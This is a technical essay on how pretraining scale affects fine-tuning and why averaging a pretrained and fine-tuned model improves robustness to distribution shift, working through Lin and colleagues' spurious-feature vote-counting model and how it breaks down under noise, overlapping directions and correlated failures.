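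| Regime | Overall scale | Relative scale | Cost of a new feature ÷ cost of an old one | Increase in cost when the old coefficient doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, independent of pretraining | 0.001 | −0.999 | 1.9 | 2.2 times |
| II. Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 0.001 | 1 | 21 | 3.8 times |
| III. Lazy, independent of pretraining | 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 times |
| IV. Rich, dependent on pretraining | 0.001 | −0.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 times |

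A high value in the fourth column means that fine-tuning is strongly biased toward reusing old features. In the last column, 2 corresponds to a Lasso penalty, which selects a few features, and 4 corresponds to a squared penalty, which gives many features a little weight each. Regime II reuses old features but hardly refines the selection. Regime I selects a few features largely independently of pretraining, and its cost ratio approaches 1 as the relative scale approaches −1. Regime III neither reuses old features nor selects a few, while Regime IV does some of both.

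The relative scale has this effect because fine-tuning replaces the last layer. If most of the pretrained weight was in that layer, replacing it leaves a network with small weights, which favour sparse solutions. If most of the weight was in the first layer, the old features stay strong.

No setting gives both the strongest reuse of pretrained features and the strongest feature selection. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already proved this trade-off exactly for networks whose weights start close to zero. They also identified a useful middle ground they named nested feature selection, where fine-tuning picks a few of the features that pretraining learned.

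The best regime depends on how the tasks overlap. Anguita and colleagues calculated the error on new data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and their results agreed with simulations. Regime I was best when the tasks shared no features, regime II when they used the same features, and regime IV when the new task needed only some of the old features. Regime II does worse in that last case because it also spreads weight over the old features that the new task doesn't need.

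These results assume pretraining learned its task perfectly. When pretraining had too little data for that, a negative relative scale could help even if the two tasks used the same features, because it let fine-tuning correct pretraining's mistakes.

### Tests on image networks and a transformer

To test the theory on a real architecture, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They repeated this with 50 random pairs of classes. To change the relative scale, they multiplied the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network by a constant. Constants below 1 improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, although the ranking of individual constants was not always consistent. Accuracy fell when they made all the initial weights larger. With intermediate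 amounts of data, it improved when they made the new last layer's weights smaller.

The representations also changed as expected in regime IV. After fine-tuning, the final layer used fewer dimensions and shared nearly all of them with the pretrained representation. The benefit of smaller early layers persisted with fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, and with a 60/40 split of the classes. It was slightly weaker with the Adam optimiser.

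They also pretrained a small transformer on addition and multiplication with remainders, using three divisors, then fine-tuned it on similar problems with nine divisors. Smaller initial embedding weights generally gave lower error. Problems whose divisors shared no prime factors with the original three were noticeably harder, which suggests the transformer reused features tied to those factors.

The best scale for the pretrained weights varies between architectures. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking all the weights of a pretrained ResNet-18 before fine-tuning improved its accuracy, but that shrinking or enlarging a vision transformer's weights reduced its accuracy. The transformer already seemed to be selecting a subset of its pretrained features without rescaling.

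None of these experiments planted a spurious feature or tested the networks on data with a reversed correlation. So they support the theory's account of how initial weights affect accuracy on the new task, but not its account of which irrelevant features survive.

### When features have no separate weights

The diagonal network's advantage comes from having separate weights for each coordinate. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) studies deep linear networks with full weight matrices, which have no preferred coordinates. The correct coefficient vectors for pretraining and fine-tuning each have length 1, with an angle θ between them. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, with unlimited data for pretraining and n examples for fine-tuning.

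When n is smaller than d, the fine-tuned network keeps its pretrained coefficients outside the span of the new data, as a plain linear model does. A network trained from scratch with very small initial weights has coefficients of zero there. Without label noise, the expected squared errors are:

- from scratch: 1 − n/d
- after fine-tuning: (1 − n/d)(2 − 2cos θ).

Fine-tuning therefore helps only if cos θ is greater than ½, meaning θ is below 60 degrees. With half as many examples as dimensions, training from scratch gives an error of 0.50, while fine-tuning gives 0.13 if θ is 30 degrees and 0.74 if it is 75 degrees. Once there are more examples than dimensions, the two methods reach the same solution.

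Retraining only the last layer does worse than fine-tuning in both of these examples. Pretraining from very small weights leaves the network with a single learned feature, pointing along the pretrained coefficients. With that feature frozen, the error cannot fall below sin²θ, which is 0.25 at 30 degrees and 0.93 at 75 degrees, however much data there is. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Representation Size* that when inputs are correlated, signal discarded by a frozen representation can also leak back through the correlations, causing the last layer to give the wrong weights to the remaining features.

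The formula for fine-tuning implies that fine-tuning a network with full weight matrices on 300 examples in 10,000 dimensions removes only 3 percent of the pretrained model's error on the new task. A diagonal network can do much better when the answer depends on few coordinates. It can then find the exact answer from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension.

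## Averaging a pretrained and a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned network has the same parameters as the pretrained network it came from, but with different values, so anyone with both networks can combine them. Weight averaging takes the mean of each parameter's two values to make a single network. Output averaging runs both networks on an input and averages their scores.

Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that weight averaging can work surprisingly well. Their method, WiSE-FT, averaged CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, with a version of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows accuracies in percent. The last column is the mean over five shifted versions of ImageNet, which include sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses.

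| Model | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Weight average | 81.7 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning gained 13 points on ImageNet but lost more than 4 on the shifted images. The averaged model kept the gain and did better on the shifted images than either the pretrained or the fine-tuned model.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed an explanation based on spurious features. They argue that a classifier can generalise better by using more of these features, and more varied ones, because each then has less influence. Most research on spurious features tries to remove them instead.

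### Images that both models get wrong

Lin and colleagues sorted the test images by whether the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and their average classified them correctly. The average got many images right that both original models got wrong, a case they call "FalseFalseTrue", so it does more than let a correct model outvote a wrong one. Both original models were right and the average wrong for only about 0.5 percent of images in each dataset. On two of the shifted datasets, the net number of FalseFalseTrue corrections exceeded the average's whole improvement over the better of the two models.

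Their illustration has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows are spotted and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and its fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass. Their scores for dog, cow and camel are:

- shape and background: (0.4, 0.6, 0)
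- shape and fur: (0.4, 0, 0.6)
- average of the two: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)

One model wrongly favours "cow" because of the grass, and the other wrongly favours "camel" because of the brown fur. Both give "dog" a score of 0.4 because of the animal's shape, so "dog" has the highest score after averaging.

Heat maps of a few images showed the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of CLIP responding to different regions, as they must if this explanation is right. But any two models with different errors could produce such corrections. The scores could look the same if each model had fitted different noise in its training data.

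### The data model

To show when this happens, Lin and colleagues analysed a model with three classes and many features, each of which is a vector. For an image of class k, feature j equals a fixed direction μ_j(k) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. If feature j is the background, its three directions stand for floor, grass and sand.

In training, every feature takes the direction of the correct class, so there are no minority groups. In the shifted distribution, the core features stay the same. Each spurious feature keeps its training direction with probability 1 − p and takes one of the three directions at random with probability p, so it points to the correct class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3. The draws are independent across features, and p measures the size of the shift.

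Each draw applies to a whole class, so one shifted distribution might put all dogs on grass. Lin and colleagues measure accuracy averaged over all possible draws.

A classifier in this model selects some of the features and adds them up, then applies a linear layer fitted to unlimited training data. That layer's weight vector for class k turns out to be the sum of μ_j(k) over the selected features. The analysis makes two assumptions:

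- Small noise: F(1/(σ(N_v + N_s)))^K ≥ 1 − ε. Here F is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, K is the number of classes, and N_v and N_s are the largest numbers of core and spurious features that a classifier can learn. The results leave out small terms that depend on ε.
- Orthogonal features: every direction μ_j(k) has length 1, and any two different directions are orthogonal. This applies to different features and also to the same feature in different classes, so "grass" is orthogonal to "sand" as well as to the shape of a cow.

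Because the feature directions are orthogonal, the classifier's scores are a count of votes. The inner product of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are not, so each selected feature adds one vote to the class it points to and none to the others. Because the noise is assumed to be small, it changes the winner with probability at most ε when one class leads by even a single vote. If two classes tie, each wins about half of the time. With σ = 0.01, 20 features and three classes, ε is about one in a million. Both assumptions are strong, and the results can change when they fail.

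### Counting the votes

In the main example, each of the two models uses two core features and three spurious ones, and they have no features in common. Take an image of a dog. Each model's two core features always vote "dog", so it can only go wrong if its spurious features gang up on one of the other classes:

| Votes of the three spurious features | Result | Probability | Contribution to error |
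|---|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong class | Wrong, 3 votes to 2 | 2p³/27 | 2p³/27 |
| Two for one wrong class, one for the other | Tie, 2 votes each | 6p³/27 | 3p³/27 |
| Any other combination | Right | 1 − 8p³/27 | 0 |

The expected error of a single model is therefore 5p³/27.

With no shared features, output averaging and weight averaging give the same predictions. The average has four core votes and six spurious ones:

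| Votes of the six spurious features | Result | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong class | Wrong, 6 to 4 | 2p⁶/729 |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the other | Wrong, 5 to 4 | 12p⁶/729 |
| Five for one wrong class, one for the right class | Tie, 5 each | 6(p/3)⁵(1 − 2p/3) |
| Four for one wrong class, two for the other | Tie, 4 each | 15p⁶/729 |

These add up to 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, the error is 13.5 percent for each model and 2.7 percent for the average.

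The averaged model's error matches Proposition 1 of Lin and colleagues, but the single model's doesn't. The proposition gives the single model's error as p³/9, which is only the contribution from ties. The full proof in their appendix gets 5p³/27. In their simulation at p = 0.9, accuracy was 86.6 percent, where 5p³/27 predicts 86.5 and p³/9 predicts 91.9, so the printed formula is almost certainly a slip. Another appendix explains the result informally but counts only outright losses, leaving out the ties that cause more than half of a single model's error. Neither problem affects the conclusion, and the corrected formula makes the benefit of averaging larger.

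### More spurious features, or more core ones?

Averaging doubles the number of core features in this example as well as the number of spurious ones. Changing the two numbers separately shows which of them helps. These are exact counts at p = 0.9:

| Core features | Spurious features | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 80.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 97.3% |

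Adding three more spurious features to a single model, without adding core features, makes it worse. The averaged model improves because it also gains two core features, for a total of four, which three spurious features could never outvote.

Variety in the spurious features does help. If the two models use different core features but the same three spurious ones, averaging their outputs counts each spurious feature twice, and accuracy stays at 86.5 percent. With six different spurious features, accuracy is 97.3 percent. The total weight on spurious features is the same in both cases, but six independent features are less likely to favor the same wrong class than three features counted twice.

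In this model, a classifier that puts a given amount of weight on spurious features does better if it spreads that weight across them, though putting no weight on them is better still.

### The general formulas

For larger numbers of features, Lin and colleagues approximate the vote count with a normal distribution. Let one model use n_v core and n_s spurious features and the other m_v and m_s, with o_v core and o_s spurious features in common. Accuracy under shift is then F_p(t), where F_p is an increasing function and t is:

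- for the first model alone: ((1 − p)n_s + n_v)/√n_s
- for output averaging: ((1 − p)(n_s + m_s) + n_v + m_v)/√(n_s + m_s + 2o_s)
- for weight averaging: ((1 − p)(n_s + m_s + 2o_s) + n_v + m_v + 2o_v)/√(n_s + m_s + 14o_s)

The numerator is the correct class's average lead over a wrong class, and the denominator is proportional to how much that lead varies. With three classes, F_p(t) is the probability that two normal variables are both positive. Each variable has mean t and variance p(5 − 3p)/3, and their covariance is p(4 − 3p)/3. The first two formulas come from Proposition 2 and the third comes from Proposition 3.

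If two models use equal numbers of each kind of feature and share no features, averaging them multiplies t by √2. The lead doubles, but its variation grows only by a factor of √2 because the spurious votes are independent.

The formula for a single model also shows when extra spurious features help by themselves. For a fixed number of core features, t falls as n_s rises to n_v/(1 − p), then rises. With five core features and p = 0.9, the turning point is 50 spurious features. Extra spurious features eventually help because, unless p = 1, each is still more likely to point to the correct class than to any particular wrong one. In an example from Lin and colleagues that falls below the turning point, one model has 5 core and 20 spurious features, and the other has 20 different spurious features and no core ones. Averaging them lowers t from 1.57 to 1.42, so the averaged model is worse than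 the first model alone.

They also use the formulas to reproduce WiSE-FT's ranking of the models on shifted images. A "pretrained" model with 2 core and 4 spurious features has t = 1.20, a "fine-tuned" one with 1 core and 6 spurious features has t = 0.65, and their average has t = 1.27. (Their appendix prints 0.97 instead of 0.65, an arithmetic slip that does not change the ranking.) Their proof gives every classifier the same accuracy on the training distribution, close to 100 percent, which contradicts their claim that the fine-tuned model would do better there because it uses more features. The theory therefore doesn't explain why fine-tuning helped on ImageNet itself.

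The normal approximation can be rough when there are few features. For a model with two core and three spurious features at p = 0.9, the approximation gives an accuracy of about 91 percent instead of 86.5 percent.

### Shared features and the choice of average

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the two models' weights worked better on shifted data than averaging their outputs, but nobody had a good explanation at the time. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to features that the two models share.

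In output averaging, a shared feature counts twice, once for each model. Weight averaging adds the two feature selections and, separately, the two linear layers. A shared feature appears twice in each sum, so it counts four times in their product, while an unshared feature still counts once. Orthogonality matters here too, because it stops one model's linear layer from responding to features that only the other selected.

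The effect therefore depends on which features the models share. The table gives exact accuracies at p = 0.9 for two models that each use two core and three spurious features, and score 86.5 percent alone:

| Shared core features | Shared spurious features | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 97.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 86.5% | 78.4% |
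| 0 | 3 | 86.5% | 67.6% |

Weight averaging can be much worse than either model alone if they share their spurious features and not their core ones. (For the third row, Proposition 5 of Lin and colleagues prints the two errors the wrong way round. Their proof and simulation both put weight averaging slightly ahead, as the exact count does.)

Proposition 6 is meant to give the condition under which weight averaging beats output averaging. When both models use the same number of features of each kind, the condition simplifies to o_v/o_s > 3(1 − p), so the ratio must exceed 0.3 at p = 0.9. This is wrong, because the fourth row has a ratio of 0.33 and weight averaging loses there by 8 points. The condition also doesn't follow from Propositions 2 and 3. If each model has 10 core and 20 spurious features and they share one of each, the condition holds, but the formulas give weight averaging a t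 of 3.57, compared with 3.70 for output averaging.

A simpler rule, based on counting votes, is that weight averaging does at least as well as output averaging whenever the models share at least as many core features as spurious ones. Compared with output averaging, weight averaging gives the correct class two extra votes for each shared core feature, and each shared spurious feature can cancel at most two of those votes. In one simulation, two models each had 5 core and 20 spurious features, of which they shared 4 core and 1 spurious. Weight averaging scored 99.9 percent and output averaging scored 98.9 percent.

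Lin and colleagues conjecture that real models usually share more of their core features than of their spurious ones, because there are few core features to learn and many spurious ones. They tested this indirectly, since nobody can list the features that CLIP uses. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions should share core features for recognising ImageNet's classes, and weight averaging beat output averaging on shifted versions of ImageNet. The two versions should share fewer core features for recognising scenes, car models, textures and dishes, because the fine-tuning didn't teach those tasks. On four datasets covering them, weight averaging was no better than output averaging. Both results fit the theory, but the two groups of datasets differ in many other ways.

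Research on inherited features gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. An inherited spurious feature, such as Salman and colleagues' yellow square, is by definition shared by the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so averaging the models can't cancel it. The earlier example with three weights shows this in a linear model, where averaging weights and averaging outputs are identical. The pretrained weights were (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the fine-tuned weights were (0.5, 0.75, 0.25), where the first weight is on the inherited spurious feature and the second weight is on the core feature. Any mixture of the two models keeps the full 0.5 on the inherited feature and still has a score of zero when both spurious features reverse.

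In a network that stays close to its pretrained weights, the two kinds of averaging differ mainly by terms that multiply a change in one layer by a change in another. If fine-tuning changes the weights very little, these terms are tiny and it hardly matters which kind of averaging is used.

### Overconfident fine-tuned models

An average is balanced only if both models give scores of similar size. Lin and colleagues represent an overconfident model by multiplying both its feature selection and its linear layer by λ, which multiplies its scores by λ². A model with scores of (2, 1, 1) gives the first class a probability of 0.58. With λ = √5, the scores become (10, 5, 5) and the probability rises to 0.99, but the predicted class stays the same.

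Proposition 4 applies this to the main example, in which each model has two core and three spurious features and none are shared. If λ is above √5, the overconfident model determines almost every prediction, and the other model matters only when the first has a tie. The error of the average becomes 2p³/27 + 5p⁶/243. At p = 0.9, the average's accuracy drops from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, which is still better than the 86.5 percent of either model alone because the other model helps break ties.

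The fine-tuned CLIP model was indeed overconfident. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, its accuracy was 37 percent while its average confidence was above 70 percent. The pretrained model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

To correct this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two standard methods that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 1 with something a little lower, and Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. They then averaged the result with the pretrained weights, a procedure they call BANG. Mean accuracies on the five shifted versions of ImageNet, in percent, were:

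| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned model alone | Averaged with the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Both | 56.6 | 64.9 |

Accuracy on ImageNet itself stayed at about 82 percent for all four averages.

Mixup also improved the fine-tuned model on its own, so the improvement from 63.0 to 64.9 percent might not come from better balance. To test balance separately, Lin and colleagues gave all the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned model a smaller share in the average, which raised accuracy to 64.1 percent. Reducing only the last layer's share left it at 63.0. The rise to 64.1 suggests that balance accounts for a good part of mixup's gain, but they chose the best share separately for each shifted dataset, which probably made the rise look somewhat larger than it would be in practice. Other ways of altering the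 training images, such as flipping, rotating or recolouring them, gave averages of only 63.1 to 63.4 percent.

### Digits with 32 colours

The CLIP experiments can't show which features are spurious, so Lin and colleagues also built MultiColorMNIST, a dataset where this is known. Each image shows a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In the training data, every patch has a colour that matches the digit's class. In the test data, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability p.

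They trained two small networks from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. Accuracies in percent, averaged over 20 repetitions, were:

| p | First network | Second network | Average of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| 0.7 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 |

Averaging more networks helped further. At p = 0.7, sixteen networks together reached 86.8 percent. Blacking out one patch at a time showed that each network relied on only some of the patches and the average relied on more.

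In a control dataset, all 32 patches had the same colour, so there was only one spurious feature. Averaging did not help on this dataset. At p = 0.7, a single network and an average of sixteen both scored 37.4 percent. With ten classes, the colour at p = 0.7 still matches the digit 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 37 percent of the time, so the networks were evidently classifying by colour alone.

This also explains much of the result with 32 colours. At p = 0.7, each patch points to the correct class 37 percent of the time and to any given wrong class only 7 percent of the time. A simple vote of all 32 patches would be right about 99 percent of the time without using the digit. The networks did worse because each used too few patches, and averaging partly made up for that. The experiment is good evidence that many independent, weakly reliable features beat a few, but it is weaker evidence about WiSE-FT, because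 both networks were trained from scratch and Lin and colleagues averaged only their outputs. They had no suitable pretrained model for this dataset and left weight averaging to future work.

### Should a model use only core features?

In Lin and colleagues' model, a classifier that uses only core features makes essentially no errors, however large the shift. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer spurious features when core ones are available. Lin and colleagues nevertheless present their results as an alternative to methods that aim to use only core features, such as Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation.

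The argument for averaging is practical. Training methods that try to isolate core features have struggled on real datasets, and invariant risk minimisation can need many training distributions. Averaging two models needs no group labels or extra training distributions, and has worked well on standard benchmarks. A classifier that relies on many spurious features may well be better than one that relies on a few.

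The two sides also measure success differently. Arjovsky and colleagues want a classifier that works under every shift, while Lin and colleagues want one that works on average over random shifts. In the main example at p = 0.9, the chance that nearly every image in a class is misclassified falls from 5.4 percent for a single model to 1.0 percent for the averaged model, but worst-group accuracy can still be zero when this happens.

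I would put more weight on a different problem, which is that the spurious features have to fail independently.

Spurious features often shift together. For example, a move to a new hospital changes the X-ray markers, the scanners and the mix of patients all at once. If the six spurious features in the main example always shifted together, the average would be right 40 percent of the time at p = 0.9, the same as each model alone.

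*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) analyses an extreme case of the same problem, in which an attacker deliberately alters the input to cause an error. It reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about feature variety. Fine-tuning a whole model makes it more vulnerable to these attacks because the model can then combine more features that are each less correlated with the label. Random errors in many weak features tend to cancel out, but an attacker can push all the features in the same direction.

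### Explanations without spurious features

*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains the benefit of averaging through bias and variance. It studies over-parameterised linear regression, where fine-tuning moves from the pretrained weights to the nearest weights that fit the new data exactly. The pretrained model has high bias because it hasn't been trained on the new task, and the fine-tuned model has high variance because it has fitted the noise in its labels. The paper proves that averaging the two models can balance these errors and lower their total.

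Averaging can reduce error even without a spurious feature or a change of distribution, as an example with a single coefficient shows. Suppose the coefficient's correct value for the new task is 1, the pretrained value is 0.5, and fine-tuning gives 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Both models have an expected squared error of 0.25. Their average has a bias of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its expected squared error is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, half as large.

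The two theories make different predictions about new data from the fine-tuning task. With unlimited training data, as Lin and colleagues assume, there is no noise to fit and averaging has nothing to improve there. Hao and colleagues predict an improvement, and found one in language models. They fine-tuned three models on a set of instructions and scored them from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions:

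| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a penalty on large weights | Penalty and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.68 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.57 | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.52 | 6.59 | 6.83 |

MT-Bench has only 80 questions. They come from a different source than the fine-tuning data, so the test may also involve some distribution shift. Still, the results show that averaging can help on the kind of task a model was fine-tuned for.

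For CLIP, averaging improved on the fine-tuned model by 0.4 points on ImageNet and 9.2 points on its shifted versions. Fitting noise would not obviously produce such a large gap between the two gains, which is some evidence for an explanation that involves the shift. Both effects could contribute, and neither group tested them against each other.

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) cites WiSE-FT as support for treating the pretrained weights as an anchor. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) divides the error of averages of several fine-tuned language models into bias, variance and covariance, where covariance measures how much the models make the same mistakes. Longer fine-tuning lowered the bias but made the models differ more, and simple averaging then did worse. If the models relied on different spurious features, they would share fewer mistakes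 and the covariance would be lower, but the decomposition does not identify which features caused the mistakes.

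## What happens when the noise and orthogonality assumptions fail

Lin and colleagues assumed very little feature noise and exactly orthogonal feature directions, which let them treat averaging as a count of votes. Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy either assumption exactly, so it matters how quickly the result breaks down as the assumptions fail. Their main example is small enough to check by hand. It has two models that each use two core and three spurious features, with no features in common. At p = 0.9, the vote count gives an accuracy of 86.5 percent for each model and 97.3 percent for their average.

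### More noise

The noise assumption requires F(1/(σn))ᴷ to be close to 1 for a model with n features, K classes and noise σ in each coordinate. With 10 classes and 20 features, the value falls steeply as σ grows:

| σ | F(1/(σn))ᴷ | Chance that noise overturns a one-vote lead over one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999997 | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 24% |

The fall is steep because noise accumulates. The model adds its n features together, and each class's weight vector is a sum of n directions, so each class's score picks up noise from all n features along each direction. The noise in that score therefore has a standard deviation of nσ.

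A prediction depends on the difference between two scores, which is √2 times noisier than either score alone. The last column accounts for this and shows that the assumption is slightly too weak for its purpose. At σ = 0.01, the chance of losing a one-vote lead is about 70 times the 0.000003 the formula allows, though still tiny.

A low value in the middle column does not have to mean low accuracy, because many predictions do not come down to one vote. On training images, the correct class leads by all n votes. The next table adds noise to the main example and gives approximate accuracies under the shift:

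| σ | One model | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 90% | 84% |

At σ = 0.2, with three classes and ten features, the formula gives only 0.33, so the theory guarantees almost nothing. But averaging the models' outputs still adds 12 points, and each model gets more than 99.9 percent of training images right.

Noise harms weight averaging more than output averaging because each model's last layer is also applied to the noise in the other model's features. The noise in each score is 10σ with weight averaging and 7.1σ with output averaging. Without noise, the two methods make identical predictions in this example. Lin and colleagues ran all their simulations at σ = 0.01, where the difference is not visible.

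### Overlapping directions

Under the orthogonality assumption, every feature in every class has its own direction, orthogonal to all the others. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but the version of CLIP that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned computes with vectors of 768 numbers, which allow at most 768 orthogonal directions. The assumption therefore fails even with one feature per class.

Some overlap is harmless. Suppose any two different directions have the same inner product ρ. Each vote still adds 1 to a class's score, but every mismatched pair of directions now adds ρ instead of zero. A class with v votes therefore scores

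(1 − ρ)v + ρn².

The last term is the same for every class, so each lead is multiplied by 1 − ρ and the class with the highest score stays the same. If "dog" beats "cow" by three votes to two in a model with five features, and ρ is 0.2, the scores are 7.4 and 6.6, so the lead falls from 1 to 0.8.

Uniform overlap therefore matters only when there is noise. Even then the effect is modest, because the noise in the difference between two scores also shrinks, by a factor of √(1 − ρ). An overlap of ρ = 0.5 has the same effect as raising σ by 41 percent.

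Uneven overlap between feature directions can change which class gets the highest score. Suppose a network has always seen grass together with spotted coats and represents the two with similar directions. Let any two spurious directions for the same class have inner product r, and keep everything else orthogonal. In a model with three spurious features, grass adds 1 to the "cow" score through its own direction and r through each of the other two spurious "cow" directions. Each spurious feature therefore adds 1 + 2r to its class's score, while each core feature still adds 1.

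Take a dog whose three spurious features point to cow, cow and camel. With orthogonal directions, "dog" and "cow" tie at two votes each. With r = 0.1, "cow" wins by 2.4 to 2. With negligible noise, the accuracies at p = 0.9 are:

| r | One model | Output averaging | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.1 | 78.4% | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 78.4% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

In a single model, an overlap r of 0.1 or 0.3 between spurious features turns ties into errors and changes nothing else. Averaging the outputs of two models keeps their last layers separate, so each spurious vote still counts as 1 + 2r. Averaging their weights merges the last layers, so each spurious feature also gains from its overlap with the three in the other model, and its vote rises to 1 + 5r. At r = 0.3 that is 2.5, and the weight-averaged model does worse than either model alone.

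The damage comes from spurious directions overlapping more than core ones. If the core directions for a class also overlapped by r, both with each other and with the spurious directions, every vote would grow by the same factor and the outcome would be the same as with no overlap.

### How orthogonal are features in real networks?

Random directions in d dimensions have inner products of typical size 1/√d. These overlaps disturb the vote count about as much as feature noise with σ = 1/√d, although the disturbance is fixed for a given model. For d = 768, the equivalent σ is 0.036. This would hardly affect a model with five features, but with 20 features it would overturn about one in six one-vote leads.

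However, learned directions are not random. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. In an experiment described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's interpretability team trained a network with 30 neurons to store 400 features. When the features were common, the network represented 30 of them with one neuron each and mostly failed to represent the rest. As they became rarer, it represented four features with three neurons, arranged as a tetrahedron, or three features with two neurons, arranged as a triangle. This overlap is uneven, because the inner product between two corners is −1/3 in a tetrahedron and −1/2 in a triangle, while directions in separate groups can be orthogonal.

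Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in large language models are more specialized than this work had suggested. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". It estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen for weak activations.

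The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the argument. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent, but some neurons did have several unrelated roles. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Within each of the four families of standard models tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

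*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the sampled cases. One neuron makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, promoting the word "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the Gospel writer.

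Features can be non-orthogonal even when the neurons are clean. Neurons are coordinates, so their axes are orthogonal by definition, but each neuron also adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, the running total that passes between a transformer's layers. A layer typically has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be orthogonal.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination of little superposition in the neurons and almost-orthogonal packing in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the similar point that even if we had a perfect list of a transformer's features, those features would still pass through the same narrow channel, where they can interfere with each other.

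The vote count also assumes that the effects of features add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained two vectors that steered a language model towards two different tasks, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. In the model of Lin and colleagues, adding two features can only add their votes. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way and accepts that other directions may still combine linearly.

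All the 2026 studies concern language models, and none compares the overlap among spurious directions with the overlap among core ones. That comparison would show whether the losses in the last table occur in practice.

### Features that fail together

Lin and colleagues build a third assumption into their definition of the shifted distribution, so it does not appear in their list. They assume that each spurious feature independently keeps its training direction or takes a random one. If a single draw determines this for all the spurious features together, they all point to the same wrong class with probability 2p/3. The correct class then loses by three votes to two in a single model and by six to four in the average, so both have an error of 2p/3 and averaging does not reduce it.

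Independence matters most between the two models. Suppose each model's three spurious features always fail together, but separately from the other model's three. The average is then wrong only if both groups land on the same wrong class, which has a probability of 2(p/3)². At p = 0.9 the three cases compare as follows:

| How the spurious features fail | One model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All six separately | 86.5% | 97.3% |
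| Together within a model, separately between models | 40% | 82% |
| All six together | 40% | 40% |

Occasional joint failures can remove much of the benefit of averaging. If all six features are drawn jointly 10 percent of the time and separately otherwise, the average's error rises from 2.7 to 8.4 percent, and joint draws account for about 70 percent of that error. Adding more models with more spurious features would not reduce the error from joint draws.

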